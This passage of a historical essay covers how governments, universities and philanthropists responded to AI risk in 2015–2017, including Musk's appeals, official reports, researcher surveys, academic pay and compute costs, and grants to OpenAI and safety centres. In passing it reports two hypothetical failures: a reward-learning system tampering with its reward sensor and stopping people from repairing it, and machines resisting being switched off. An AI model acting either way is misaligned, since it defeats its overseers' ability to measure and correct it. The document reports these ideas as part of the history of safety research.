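Musk made his most prominent request two years later, on 15 July 2017, before the National Governors Association in Rhode Island. He called AI "the greatest risk we face as a civilization" and urged government to intervene quickly (Morris, 2017, *Elon Musk Says Artificial Intelligence Is the ‘Greatest Risk We Face’*). He argued that governments normally regulate a technology after it has hurt people, which would be too late with AI. He complained that the public could not grasp the danger "until people see robots going down the street killing people" (NBC News, *Elon Musk's first foray into high-level politics looked very different*).

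Doug Ducey, the governor of Arizona, had spent his time in office cutting regulations, and he asked how anyone could write rules before knowing what they were dealing with. Musk answered that an agency should first learn as much as possible about what companies were doing, and that rules should come afterwards. Within three weeks, *Elon Musk Thinks Governments Should Study Artificial Intelligence* (Korosec, 2017) reported the same modest version of his request.

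A national government could have set up a body to study AI and question companies fairly easily, and much more easily than it could have carried out Altman's 2015 plan. But Musk was speaking to state governors, who could not create a federal agency. He is not known to have followed the speech with a bill or sustained lobbying of Congress. He was also on the board of OpenAI, whose leaders were discussing that summer how to raise far more money and move faster.

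By September 2018, Elon Musk had given up pushing for AI regulation. "This was futile. I tried for years," he told Joe Rogan, according to The Singju Post's transcript. He said carmakers had resisted seat belts for more than a decade while the death toll rose, and that ten years would be too long to wait once AI had become dangerous.

### The White House answer

The Obama administration gave the most considered official reply. In May 2016 Ed Felten, a computer scientist and deputy US chief technology officer, announced four public workshops on AI, covering law and governance, uses for the public good, safety and control, and social and economic effects. The White House also asked for public comments and received 161 responses. MIRI was one of the groups worried about AI risk that responded, and it mainly argued for technical research on safety.

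On 12 October 2016 the National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across the US government, published *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*. The report described the idea of an intelligence explosion, acknowledged that in the worst case it could end in human extinction, and noted that "some influential industry leaders" had recently drawn attention to such fears. But it concluded that long-term concerns about superintelligent AI "should have little impact on current policy".

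The council argued that the government's policies in the near and medium term should be almost exactly the same whether or not the fears were justified. It said the government should deal with the safety, security and privacy problems of existing systems, which would build the skills to handle worse problems, and pay for research on the longer term. The council therefore postponed any special treatment of the risk without rejecting the risk itself.

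The argument has merit. A government that cannot check the software in a self-driving car will not be able to manage a superintelligence. Stuart Russell and his co-authors had also devoted much of their request to research on making today's systems reliable. The weak point is the claim that the two sets of policies are almost the same. Some measures, such as the power to inspect a leading laboratory or to halt a system that is improving itself, make sense only if the long-term risk is real. They would also take years to establish, so a government that waits for clear evidence may not have them in time.

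The council partly met this objection. It recommended that a government subcommittee track AI progress, especially milestones that might show general AI was getting closer, and report regularly to senior officials. It recommended watching other countries in the same way. It also asked companies to keep the government informed of their general progress, including whether they expected to reach a milestone soon. These recommendations resemble the first of Altman's five points, except that companies would have volunteered the information. The officials foresaw that commercial competition might make laboratories more secretive and harder to monitor. But Obama had three months left in office, and no public series of milestone reports followed under his successor.

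In a *Wired* interview published the same day, Obama separated specialised AI from general AI and said that most people were worrying about their jobs, not about a singularity. He had told his national security team to worry less for now about machines taking over the world and more about hostile people using AI tools to break into important systems. Joi Ito, the director of the MIT Media Lab, told him that general AI would need a dozen or two breakthroughs, which people could watch for, and Obama joked that somebody should stay close to the power cord. Obama thought government should regulate a technology with "a relatively light touch" in its early stages and invest heavily in research.

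Obama also postponed the issue, but he knew the argument and had thought about where it ranked among his problems. In his joke, he left out Bostrom's warning that machines might resist being switched off.

### Congress and the Treasury

On 30 November 2016, the Senate's subcommittee on space, science and competitiveness, chaired by Ted Cruz, held a hearing called "The Dawn of Artificial Intelligence". Greg Brockman testified for OpenAI, alongside witnesses from Microsoft, Carnegie Mellon University, NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory and a cancer hospital. The hearing was probably the best opportunity in these years to ask Congress for a regulator. The five witnesses talked mostly about the benefits of AI, research funding, data and the supply of skilled people. None of them asked for anything like the agency Altman had proposed, and the senators had no request for oversight of advanced AI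 to respond to.

Members of Congress from both parties introduced the FUTURE of Artificial Intelligence Act in December 2017. The bill defined artificial general intelligence, which was unusual for the time, but it would have created only an advisory committee in the Department of Commerce. It did not pass.

In March 2017, Axios asked Steven Mnuchin, Donald Trump's first Treasury secretary, whether AI would take American jobs. He said that the subject was "not even on my radar screen" and was 50 to 100 years away. Writers often cite this remark as proof that the new administration was not interested, and it comes closer than any other official answer to a flat rejection. It shows how little attention a senior economic official was paying to AI. But Mnuchin was rejecting the prospect of mass unemployment, and he did not directly address whether AI could cause a catastrophe.

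### London and Brussels

In Britain, the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee published *Robotics and artificial intelligence* on the same day as the White House report. The committee judged it "too soon to set down sector-wide regulations for this nascent field", but it wanted scrutiny to start at once and recommended a standing commission on AI at the Alan Turing Institute, the national centre for data science. Instead of setting up that commission, the government announced a Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation in November 2017, an advisory body that worked mostly on problems such as bias and targeted advertising.

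A House of Lords committee came to a similar view in April 2018, in *AI in the UK: ready, willing and able?* The committee concentrated on systems that were in use or close to it. It wrote that "blanket AI-specific regulation, at this stage, would be inappropriate" and left the matter to each industry's existing regulators. It also proposed five principles for a voluntary code, the last of which was that AI should never have the autonomous power to "hurt, destroy or deceive human beings". This principle resembles the rules Altman wanted to build into the first superhuman machine, and it has the same defect, since nobody knew how to make a machine obey it.

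Both committees had a practical reason for postponing general regulation and turning to nearer problems. A regulator of medical devices or financial trading already had staff, legal powers and a list of firms to inspect. A regulator of superintelligence would have had only a few research groups to inspect, and DeepMind was the only prominent one in Britain.

The European Parliament came closest to putting the long-term worry into an official text. In May 2016 Mady Delvaux, a member from Luxembourg, drafted a report on civil law rules for robots. She wrote that AI might surpass human intellectual capacity within a few decades, and that if people did not prepare, this could threaten their control over their own creation and even "the survival of the species". Members cut most of that sentence before the Parliament adopted the resolution on 16 February 2017, by 396 votes to 123. They kept the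 statement that AI could surpass human intellect in the long term, but dropped the timeline of a few decades and the threat to survival.

The rest of the resolution deals with liability for accidents, self-driving cars, care robots and jobs. In it, the Parliament also asks the European Commission to consider a European agency for robotics and AI. This was closer to Altman's request than anything in Washington, but the members wanted an agency to advise on robots in general, and it would probably have had little to do with DeepMind's research. The Parliament cannot propose EU legislation itself, and the Commission did not create the agency.

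### What officials had to go on

Most experts agreed with the officials who postponed the question. The White House council wrote that general AI would not arrive "for at least decades" and called this the consensus of private-sector experts. In September 2016, a panel of researchers convened by Stanford University had reported that it found no cause for concern that AI was an imminent threat to humankind. The panel also said that attempts to regulate AI in general would be misguided because AI is not any one thing. Most respondents to the White House's request for comments also advised against broad regulation. Even Altman, who was worried about advanced AI, had written that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably still decades away".

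Surveys of researchers showed more uncertainty. In 2016, Katja Grace and colleagues asked 352 machine learning researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of this within 45 years and a 10% chance within nine. The median respondent put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, at 5%. Grace's team did not publish these results until 2017, but the White House council had cited an earlier survey, in which half of the researchers thought general AI was at least 50% likely by 2040.

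Officials and risk-concerned people could therefore read the same forecasts and draw different conclusions. An official who plans for the most likely case sees several decades in which to act. Russell and his co-authors took the fire-insurance view, under which a 10% chance within nine years is already a reason to prepare. The officials accepted this reasoning for research, which is cheap and does little harm if the danger never arrives, but not for regulation, which could slow down a useful industry. The White House report's forecast of "at least decades" was ordinary in 2016, but it looks poor now, since ten years later Hassabis was telling his staff that AGI was close.

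Officials also had very few proposals they could have adopted as written. Musk asked for oversight in general and later for an agency that would start by learning about AI. Altman's second point depended on an undefined "checkpoint", his third was technically impossible, and his fifth was a wish for a plan. The most usable idea was that companies should regularly show regulators what their systems could do, but someone would still have had to decide which companies must report.

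Governments found a workable test only much later. In October 2023 Joe Biden ordered companies to report any AI model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, a rule that Donald Trump revoked in January 2025. Such a threshold would have made little sense in 2015, because extra compute did not yet give a laboratory much of a lead. A regulator would have had to judge research programmes by their ambitions, and few groups besides DeepMind admitted to wanting AGI.

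More precise requests might not have been enough. In July 2015 Musk, Hassabis, Stephen Hawking and thousands of others signed a Future of Life Institute letter calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons "beyond meaningful human control". States already had a forum for negotiating a ban, the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, under which they had banned blinding lasers. Governments set up a formal group of experts, which first met in November 2017, but ten years after the letter they had still not agreed on a ban.

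## Why did universities not host the work?

Universities took on part of the work. Between 2005 and 2016, Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Berkeley all started centres or programmes to study the long-term effects of AI or ways to make it safe. None assembled a large team to build AGI. IDSIA, a small Swiss institute attached to two universities, probably came closest. Its scientific director, Jürgen Schmidhuber, had said for decades that he wanted to build a machine cleverer than himself. Shane Legg wrote his doctoral thesis there but went on to pursue the goal at a company.

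Academic opinion, pay and compute could each explain why universities did not host the work. But they took effect at different times, and only some of them were serious obstacles when OpenAI's founders chose a home for their lab in 2015.

### What the academic centres were for

Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute opened at Oxford in 2005 with three years of funding. Sandberg (2024), one of its longest-serving researchers, found it surprising in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* that the institute ever started, since academic funders prefer prestigious work with a track record, a clear target and an obvious home in one discipline. In its first years it had only three salaried researchers besides Bostrom, and they took on less relevant projects to pay the bills. AI became a main subject around 2011, after a chapter on it in Bostrom's planned book about existential risk grew into *Superintelligence*.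 The institute hired its first technical AI safety researchers in 2011 and 2012. Hassabis spoke at its conference in January 2011, soon after founding DeepMind, so people at Oxford knew early on that a company was trying to build AGI, and they studied what might follow from that.

CSER, at Cambridge, followed in 2012. According to the University of Cambridge's *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk*, the philosopher Huw Price, the astronomer Martin Rees and the software entrepreneur Jaan Tallinn started it because they thought risks to the whole species needed far more scientific study. AI was one of several such risks.

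The second Cambridge centre dealt only with AI. The Oxford Martin School's *£10 million grant for research into impacts of machine intelligence* (2015) announced the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence on 4 December 2015, a week before OpenAI's launch. The centre was based at Cambridge, with partners at Oxford, Imperial College London and Berkeley. Its organisers said on the Future of Life Institute's website that it would have the safe long-term development of AI at its core but a broader remit than CSER's interest in catastrophes. It brought computer scientists together with philosophers and social scientists to study AI's short- and long-term effects on the world.

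Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, which began in 2014, has no laboratory. Every five years, a standing committee recruits a panel of experts to write a report. The first panel had seventeen members. *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (2016), their report, considers how AI might change a typical North American city within fifteen years. It covers transport, health care, schools and jobs, and leaves out military uses.

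In August 2016 Stuart Russell launched the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, which gave the subject a place in a leading computer science department. The center works on value alignment, which Conn (2016), in *New Center for Human-Compatible AI*, described as training systems to understand what a person really wants instead of relying on their initial programming. In a paper that year, Russell and his colleagues framed the problem as a game between a person and a robot. Both score points for whatever the person values, but only the person knows what that is, so the robot has to learn it from what the person does. Such a robot has some reason to accept correction, because a person's objection is evidence about the goal. The center's main funder was Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that grew out of GiveWell. Open Philanthropy explained the grant in *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible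 AI* (2016), writing that an academic centre could help establish AI safety as a field and make it easier for researchers to learn about it.

Universities are good at work that a handful of people can do on ordinary salaries, that produces papers, and that students can write theses on. But building AGI needed the kind of team that Hassabis and Legg had started a company to assemble, where the group would get most of the credit.

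### What AI researchers thought

Most academics in the field were not trying to build AGI. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) described general AI as only a long-term guiding idea for most current research, with a small minority pursuing it directly. In 2012 and 2013, they had asked four groups when machines would be able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Among 72 people who had attended AGI conferences in Oxford, the median answer for a 50% chance was 2040. Among 29 of the 100 most-cited authors in AI, it was 2050. These two groups disagreed more about the danger. On average, the conference-goers put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 24%, and the highly cited authors put it at 8%.

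Only 29 of the 100 leading authors replied, and those who found the question interesting were probably more likely to reply. Walsh (2017) objected in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* that only these 29 of the 170 respondents were leading experts, and that the largest group came from the AGI conferences and typically predicted earlier dates.

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a larger survey of machine learning researchers, run in 2016, which is more useful here because 82% of the respondents worked in universities. The survey showed them an excerpt from Russell's argument about why highly advanced AI might be dangerous. About 70% thought it pointed to a problem of at least moderate importance, and nearly half wanted society to give more priority to research on reducing AI's risks. But 63% thought that working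 on this problem now was less valuable than working on other problems in the field.

Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, drew a more sceptical conclusion from similar opinions. In March 2016 he asked fellows of the main American AI society when "we will achieve Superintelligence", and 80 of 193 replied, according to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*. None expected it within 10 years, 7.5% expected it in 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years, and 25% said never. Etzioni concluded that few experts considered AI a threat to humanity. Dafoe and Russell replied in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* that he had not asked about threats. Russell had himself answered "more than 25 years", though he was about as worried as anyone in the field. They added that Etzioni could equally have reported that 75% of experts thought superintelligence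 was inevitable.

Prominent academics were often blunter than the survey respondents. The Stanford panel wrote that no race of superhuman robots was "on the horizon or probably even possible". Andrew Ng, who had left full-time teaching at Stanford for the Chinese company Baidu, compared worrying about evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Geoffrey Hinton was gloomier. In a November 2015 New Yorker profile of Bostrom, he said he expected human-level AI no sooner than 2070 and thought political systems would use it to terrorise people. When Bostrom asked why he did the research, Hinton answered that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet".

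These opinions mattered more in a university than in a company. An academic who wants to start a big laboratory has to persuade a department, a hiring committee and several anonymous reviewers, most of whom will share the field's usual view, while DeepMind's founders had to persuade the investor Peter Thiel. If a tenth of the field holds a belief, that can be enough people to staff a startup, but they can still lose nearly every faculty vote.

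Opinion in the field does not fully explain why universities did not host the work, because a laboratory did not need the support of most researchers. OpenAI began with about ten people, several of whom had just finished doctorates, and its launch announcement listed Yoshua Bengio and the Berkeley professor Pieter Abbeel among its advisers. Some of the best academics in the field were evidently willing to help an organisation with this goal, and quite possibly a few of them would have joined one on a campus.

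### What the researchers could earn

On 21 February 2016, Greg Brockman sent Musk and Altman a summary of what OpenAI and its competitors were paying. OpenAI had first offered its founding researchers $175,000 a year. The day after the launch, it added $100,000 to each salary and asked them to promise to ignore all counteroffers. They also got 0.25% of YC's stock, worth roughly $260,000 at Brockman's rate of $125,000 for 0.12%. New recruits were getting $175,000 plus a $125,000 bonus, which they could take as stock in YC or SpaceX.

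Competitors' offers varied widely. Facebook had verbally offered Wojciech Zaremba about $1.25 million a year and was paying another researcher $800,000, much of it in stock. Apple was offering people $550,000 in cash. DeepMind had offered John Schulman $250,000 in total, which he thought he could negotiate up to $300,000.

Universities paid far less than most of this. A full professor of computer science at an American research university typically earned about $150,000 for a nine-month academic year, and an assistant professor about $100,000. The US National Institutes of Health, whose pay scale many universities used as a guide, set the stipend for a new postdoctoral researcher at $43,692 a year in 2016. OpenAI paid its interns $9,000 a month, more than twice that rate, and Brockman worried that this was too little.

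The gap was even wider for the most sought-after people. OpenAI paid Ilya Sutskever more than $1.9 million in 2016, according to its tax return for that year. It paid Abbeel $425,000, although he had taken leave from Berkeley and joined only in June.

But no law stopped a university from paying such sums. OpenAI was then a charity under the same section of US tax law as Stanford, and charities may pay whatever is reasonable for the job. State universities paid their most successful football coaches several million dollars a year. The obstacle was mostly internal. If a dean had paid a 29-year-old machine learning researcher four times as much as a senior chemistry professor, the chemists would have objected. A university also had no stock to offer, whereas OpenAI could draw on the appeal of its founders' companies.

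Researchers did not always take the highest offer, either. Zaremba turned down Facebook to become one of OpenAI's founders, giving up perhaps $700,000 a year even if he got the YC stake annually. Going from OpenAI's founding salary to an assistant professor's would have meant a much smaller cut. People willing to give up so much for a cause might have accepted a university salary too, particularly if it came with good colleagues and no teaching. A campus laboratory would have lost some recruits because of the low pay, but probably not all of them.

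Academics had been moving to companies for some time. Google hired Hinton in 2013 and Facebook hired Yann LeCun later that year, though both men kept university posts. In early 2015 Uber took about 40 people from one robotics centre at Carnegie Mellon University. *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)* (Jurowetzki et al., 2021) traced such moves through the affiliations on scientific papers, and found that researchers who worked on deep learning or whose papers had more impact were more likely to leave. The economists Michael Gofman and Zhao Jin found that the departures of AI professors between 2004 and 2018 reduced the number of AI startups that students at the affected universities went on to found. The share of new AI PhDs in North America who went into industry rose from about 21% in 2004 to about 70% in 2020, according to *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research* (Ahmed, Wahed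 and Thompson, 2023).

### Money that Oxford could not spend

Universities can be difficult places to work even for researchers who have money. Open Philanthropy gave Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute £13.3 million in 2018, but Sandberg writes that much of it remained unspent because the Faculty of Philosophy had too few administrators to handle hiring and then froze it. The institute's largest team, which worked on AI governance, left the university in 2021 to escape the faculty's restrictions. One administrator invented a joke unit, the "Oxford", equal to the 308 emails needed to get one small grant into the institute's account after both the funder and the university had approved it. In its closing statement, the institute described increasing "administrative headwinds" and said that the faculty had frozen fundraising and hiring in 2020. The institute closed on 16 April 2024.

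Sandberg is not neutral, and the faculty would presumably tell the story differently. A philosophy faculty was also an odd place for a team of 40 people with interests from biosecurity to machine learning, and an engineering school might have suited it better. Still, no university could have raised everyone's salary by $100,000 within a day, as OpenAI's founders did.

Universities have managed very large technical projects when a government wanted them to. The University of California ran Los Alamos during the Manhattan Project and for decades afterwards, and Caltech runs the Jet Propulsion Laboratory for NASA. Such laboratories have their own staff, budgets and management, and their researchers do not have to fit into an academic department. They also have a government sponsor, and no government had offered to sponsor a laboratory of this kind for AGI.

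### From two GPUs to five thousand

For the first few years of deep learning, a good university group could afford the computers. In 2012, at the University of Toronto, Alex Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton trained the network that made the method famous in under a week on two GPUs. Google used about 1,000 machines that year to train a network that learned to recognise cats. In 2013 a Stanford group trained a network of similar size on three machines with GPUs.

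In two emails to Musk in the summer of 2017, which OpenAI (2024) later published, Sutskever explained why this had changed. In the first, on 12 June, he wrote that a laboratory could use a large cluster to run many experiments side by side or to run one big experiment quickly. He attributed 95% of progress to big, fast experiments. Until recently, he wrote, Google's clusters had put it ahead of academics only in the number of experiments it could run, which was "not a great advantage."

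Then several groups learned to run a single experiment on hundreds of processors. In his second email, on 12 July, Sutskever mentioned a recent Facebook paper that showed training speeding up almost in proportion to the number of GPUs, up to 256. At that rate, 256 GPUs can do in about a week what would take one GPU five years. This mattered to him because he thought breakthroughs had consistently come from models that took seven to ten days to train. If an experiment takes much longer, people lose track of what they were testing. So the number of GPUs that can work together limits how large a network researchers can usefully try. He estimated that the smallest competitive cluster had become 10 to 100 times larger.

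OpenAI had 600 GPUs and Sutskever wanted 5,000. He estimated that the equipment would cost up to $12 million and that running it over the next year would cost another $5–6 million, for a total of up to $18 million.

Academic grants were much smaller. The average research grant from the US National Science Foundation (NSF) was somewhat under $200,000 a year. A professor who spent all of it on hardware could have bought around 70 GPUs at Sutskever's price, with nothing left for electricity or students. The NSF's main programme for buying scientific instruments would pay up to $4 million, a third of the equipment cost. Bostrom's institute won €2 million from the European Research Council, one of the most generous grants open to an individual academic in Europe. OpenAI's first-year bill would have been seven or eight times that amount, and about three times the $5,555,550 that Open Philanthropy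 gave Russell's centre for five years. Sutskever expected the spending to grow exponentially each year.

He was asking Musk for money, so he had a reason to make hardware sound decisive. Later events mostly support him. Ahmed and his co-authors found that industry's share of the largest AI models rose from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021. Stanford's *AI Index Report 2025* attributed nearly 90% of notable models in 2024 to industry, up from 60% in 2023. The exact share depends on which models the compilers consider notable, but nobody disputes that it has risen.

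Public institutions did own machines of the right size. Blue Waters, a supercomputer that the University of Illinois opened in 2013 with NSF money, had more than 4,000 GPUs, and Titan, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, had 18,688. Their GPUs were older and slower than the ones OpenAI wanted, and AI researchers would have had to compete for time with physicists, chemists and climate scientists. With access to about 4,000 processors of a national supercomputer, two Swiss universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, trained Apertus, a language model with 70 billion parameters, which they released in September 2025. It was a serious piece of engineering, though well behind the best commercial models. Universities could not buy the necessary hardware with ordinary grants, but a government could have provided it.

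### Compute and the choice of 2015

OpenAI's founders chose a private laboratory in December 2015, a year and a half before Sutskever described the new threshold. In *AI and Compute* (2018), Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, then at OpenAI, estimated that the largest results between 2014 and 2016 used 10 to 100 GPUs. At the price in Sutskever's email, 100 GPUs would have cost about $270,000. A strong university group with one rich donor could easily have afforded that.

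The founders also did not think hardware was the main problem at the time. On 19 February 2016 Sutskever told Musk that AI still lacked key ideas, that "powerful ideas are produced by top people", and that massive clusters were well worth getting but less important. He said computers might also be too slow, but that nobody could tell. Concern about computing capacity grew over the following months. In September 2016 Microsoft offered OpenAI computing with a list price of $60 million for $10 million over three years, and Altman told Musk that the team wanted more certainty about capacity. A shortage of compute in 2017 could have caused a decision in 2015 only if the founders foresaw it, and Sutskever's email suggests that they mostly did not.

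Pay and the freedom to hire quickly are better explanations for that date. The founders were competing with Google and Facebook for a few dozen people and had to make large offers within days. Academic opinion also mattered, mainly because it meant no university was already trying to build AGI and looking for staff. But the 2015 emails made public so far contain no proposal to put the laboratory in a university, and no university is known to have turned one down. In his first detailed plan, in June 2015, Altman already had a spare YC building in Mountain View in mind.

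If he had asked a university to host the laboratory and it had agreed, the university would have had trouble paying for compute within two years. The laboratory would then have needed $17–18 million for a single year's expansion, and more the year after. The university would have had to find a government, a company or an exceptionally generous donor to pay, or let the researchers leave.

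## How much money did philanthropy offer, and for what?

Few donors would have paid $18 million for one year of a laboratory's hardware, but some were already giving sums of that order to work on AI. Between January 2015 and the end of 2017 they announced a little over $90 million for research on AI's risks and its effects on society. These were the main grants:

| Date | Donor | Recipient | Amount | Period | Purpose |
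|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2015 | Elon Musk | Future of Life Institute | $10 million | First $6 million over three years | Research grants to keep AI safe and beneficial |
| August 2015 | Open Philanthropy | Future of Life Institute | $1,186,000 | Up to three years | More projects in the same competition |
| December 2015 | Leverhulme Trust | Cambridge and three partner universities | £10 million (about $15 million) | Ten years | Centre for the Future of Intelligence |
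| August 2016 | Open Philanthropy | UC Berkeley | $5,555,550 | Five years | Center for Human-Compatible AI |
| January 2017 | Omidyar Network, Reid Hoffman, Knight Foundation and two others | Ethics and Governance of AI Fund | $27 million | — | Research on AI in the public interest |
| March 2017 | Open Philanthropy | OpenAI | $30 million | Three years | General support, with a board seat |
| October 2017 | Open Philanthropy | MIRI | $3,750,000 | Three years | General support |

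Open Philanthropy recommends grants, and in these years most of the money came from Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. The table's amount for the 2015 grant matches Good Ventures' *Future of Life Institute — Artificial Intelligence Risk Reduction*, and its amount for Berkeley matches the announcement by the Center for Human-Compatible AI (2016). The source for the last grant in the table is Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)*.

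Well over a quarter of the total went to work that had little to do with superintelligence. Omidyar Network and Reid Hoffman each put $10 million into the Ethics and Governance of AI Fund, the Knight Foundation put in $5 million, and the Hewlett Foundation and the investor Jim Pallotta added $1 million each. The fund mainly supported centres at Harvard and MIT that studied subjects such as automated decisions in the courts and the spread of news online.

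### A competition for $6 million

The Future of Life Institute used Musk's gift to hold the first grants competition that explicitly invited mainstream academics to work on AI safety. Nearly 300 teams applied and 37 won. The winners included groups at Berkeley and Oxford that wanted AI systems to learn people's preferences by observing their behavior, a Carnegie Mellon project on systems that explain their decisions, and a Stanford study of AI's economic effects.

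Musk limited the first round to $6 million and required the institute to spend $2 million a year for three years. This was awkward because one-year projects spend all their money in the first year. Open Philanthropy's staff read the applications and decided that good proposals would go unfunded, so it added $1.2 million. It also persuaded some applicants to spread their budgets over a longer period. The average award was a little under $200,000.

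The organisers told finalists that requests below $100,000 had a better chance, and let universities take at most 15% for overheads. Some strong applicants withdrew between rounds. Open Philanthropy thought the tight budgets might partly explain these withdrawals, and also why deep learning, the most important method in the field, was somewhat under-represented among the winners. Still, the shortage it identified was about a million dollars, and one donor covered it within months.

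### What Open Philanthropy thought money could buy

Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, announced in May 2016 that AI risk would be a major priority for the year. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), he defined "transformative AI" as AI that causes a change at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. He put the chance of such AI within 20 years at 10% or more, though he was much more confident that the chance was at least 1%. He thought it might easily take more than a century.

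In a longer essay for Open Philanthropy that month, he judged the cause by how important it was, how neglected it was, and whether anyone could make progress on it. He argued for its importance much as Russell had with fire insurance, saying that if the stakes are large enough, even a one-in-ten chance outweighs more certain benefits elsewhere. He worried about misuse, such as by a dictatorship with an overwhelming technological advantage, and about accidents, in which a capable system pursues a badly specified goal. He doubted that catastrophic accidents were very likely overall, but had found no clear argument that they would be easy to prevent.

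The third test had deterred him for years, because work on a distant technology could be useless by the time it arrived. He changed his mind partly because he now took shorter timelines seriously and partly because researchers had shown him problems they could already work on. One concerned programs that learn from a reward, as DeepMind's Atari player learned from the game's score. A much more capable program might learn to get the highest reward by tampering with the sensor that reports it and preventing people from repairing the sensor.

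Karnofsky mainly wanted to spend money on people, so that more able researchers would understand the subject when it became urgent. He planned to support existing groups, academic centres, grant competitions, workshops, policy analysis and fellowships. He saw few "shovel-ready" grants, meaning ones his staff could assess and recommend quickly. Open Philanthropy was limited more by staff time than by money, and he was not sure it would find any very large opportunities in 2016.

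Karnofsky wrote that government regulation of AI at the time "would probably be unhelpful or even counterproductive", since it might slow useful work or drive research abroad. He also worried that people he paid to study misuse would have an incentive to draw attention to it, making premature rules more likely. He was willing to fund credible analysis of whether and when governments should intervene, even if the analysts argued against it for the foreseeable future. So in 2016 the largest donor still looking for grants to make in this field did not want to fund calls for regulation like the one Altman had made a year earlier. Karnofsky mentioned that some government funders were interested in AI risk, but thought that they operated "under heavy constraints".

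The Berkeley grant shows how cautiously Open Philanthropy spent. Open Philanthropy reported Stuart Russell's estimate that a fully funded centre could spend $1.5–2 million in its first year and eventually about $7 million a year. The grant averaged $1.1 million a year, and Open Philanthropy thought the centre had only an even chance of spending $2 million a year within two years. It also listed Russell's other funding, including about $280,000 from DARPA, the US military's research agency, so the government was already paying for a little of this work, though Russell had much more from private sources.

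### Thirty million dollars and a board seat

OpenAI first approached Open Philanthropy about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy responded with a much larger proposal. It would give OpenAI $10 million a year for three years, which OpenAI could spend as it liked. Karnofsky would join the board and, with one other director, oversee OpenAI's work on safety and governance. He planned to visit about once a week and to press for research on alignment, the subject of Russell's centre.

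Open Philanthropy (2017) wrote that the case for its grant to OpenAI depended more on the partnership than on the money, and above all on the chance to influence OpenAI's approach to safety. Open Philanthropy wanted to be close to an organisation outside universities and government that was trying to build transformative AI, was advancing the state of the art and employed top researchers. Only OpenAI and DeepMind clearly met these criteria, and DeepMind belonged to Google and presumably had no board seat to offer a charity.

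Open Philanthropy expected readers to ask why this grant was so much larger than its others. It answered that Open Philanthropy's work would matter most if transformative AI came within 20 years, and that in that case OpenAI would probably have far more influence than any group that only studied the risks. This argument is reasonable if a donor assumes, as Open Philanthropy did, that private labs will build advanced AI. The grant gave it a say in one of those labs. In explaining the grant, it did not discuss whether a public laboratory would be better.

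Open Philanthropy had doubted OpenAI's early emphasis on distributing AI as widely as possible, because some discoveries might need to stay secret, but by 2017 it was no longer aware of any clear disagreement. The two organisations also had close personal ties. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, two of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers, worked at OpenAI and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy disclosed these ties, which were a conflict of interest, though its advisers may still have been right about OpenAI.

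Hoffman (2017), a blogger unrelated to the grant and not the investor Reid Hoffman, was more critical in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*. He argued that the sum was too small to matter to OpenAI, which must therefore have wanted something else. He thought it got the approval of people who worried about AI risk. By his count, the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. A commenter in the forum discussion *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat* similarly recalls that Altman did not press for the deal and was more or less "no worries if not" about it.

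The $10 million made up 30% of the contributions OpenAI received in 2017, a share that is easy to underestimate because OpenAI had announced $1 billion in funding. The board seat also became more valuable than expected. When Musk left in February 2018, OpenAI named a board of four that included Karnofsky. Its tax returns list him as a director until 2021, so he was on the board when OpenAI created its capped-profit company.

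### The $1 billion pledge

OpenAI's founders chose the $1 billion figure partly for effect. According to OpenAI (2024), Brockman and Altman had planned to raise $100 million. In a November 2015 reply, which OpenAI published, Musk said they needed a much bigger number "to avoid sounding hopeless" and suggested $1 billion. He promised, "I will cover whatever anyone else doesn't provide."

In December, OpenAI announced that its donors had together committed $1 billion, though it expected to spend only a tiny fraction of this in the next few years. It named the donors as Musk, Altman, Brockman, Reid Hoffman, Peter Thiel, Jessica Livingston of Y Combinator, Amazon Web Services, the Indian company Infosys and YC Research, a charity that Y Combinator had set up. It did not give a timetable or say how much each donor had committed.

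A pledge is money promised, while a contribution is money received. US charities report contributions each year on a tax return called Form 990, and ProPublica's *Openai Inc* collects OpenAI's returns. The cloud computing figures below come from the same returns, as reported in TechCrunch's *Elon Musk used to say he put $100M in OpenAI* (2023).

| Year | Contributions | Total expenses | Cloud computing |
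|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $13.8 million | $11.2 million | $2.3 million |
| 2017 | $33.2 million | $28.7 million | $7.9 million |
| 2018 | $49.9 million | $51.5 million | $30.6 million |
| 2019 | $33.6 million | $3.3 million | — |
| 2020 | $2.7 million | $13.0 million | — |

OpenAI received $133.2 million in contributions from 2016 to 2021, about 13% of the pledge. It spent nearly everything it received until 2019, when its expenses fell because most of the staff and costs moved to the new company.

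Two gifts account for every dollar of contributions on OpenAI's return for 2016. Musk gave $10 million through YC.org, another charity connected with Altman, because OpenAI did not yet have its tax exemption. Altman lent OpenAI $3.75 million and then forgave the debt with interest, which counted as a gift of $3,784,637. ABC News' *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company* reports that OpenAI's application for tax exemption listed a $10 million loan from Altman, so he may have offered more than OpenAI borrowed.

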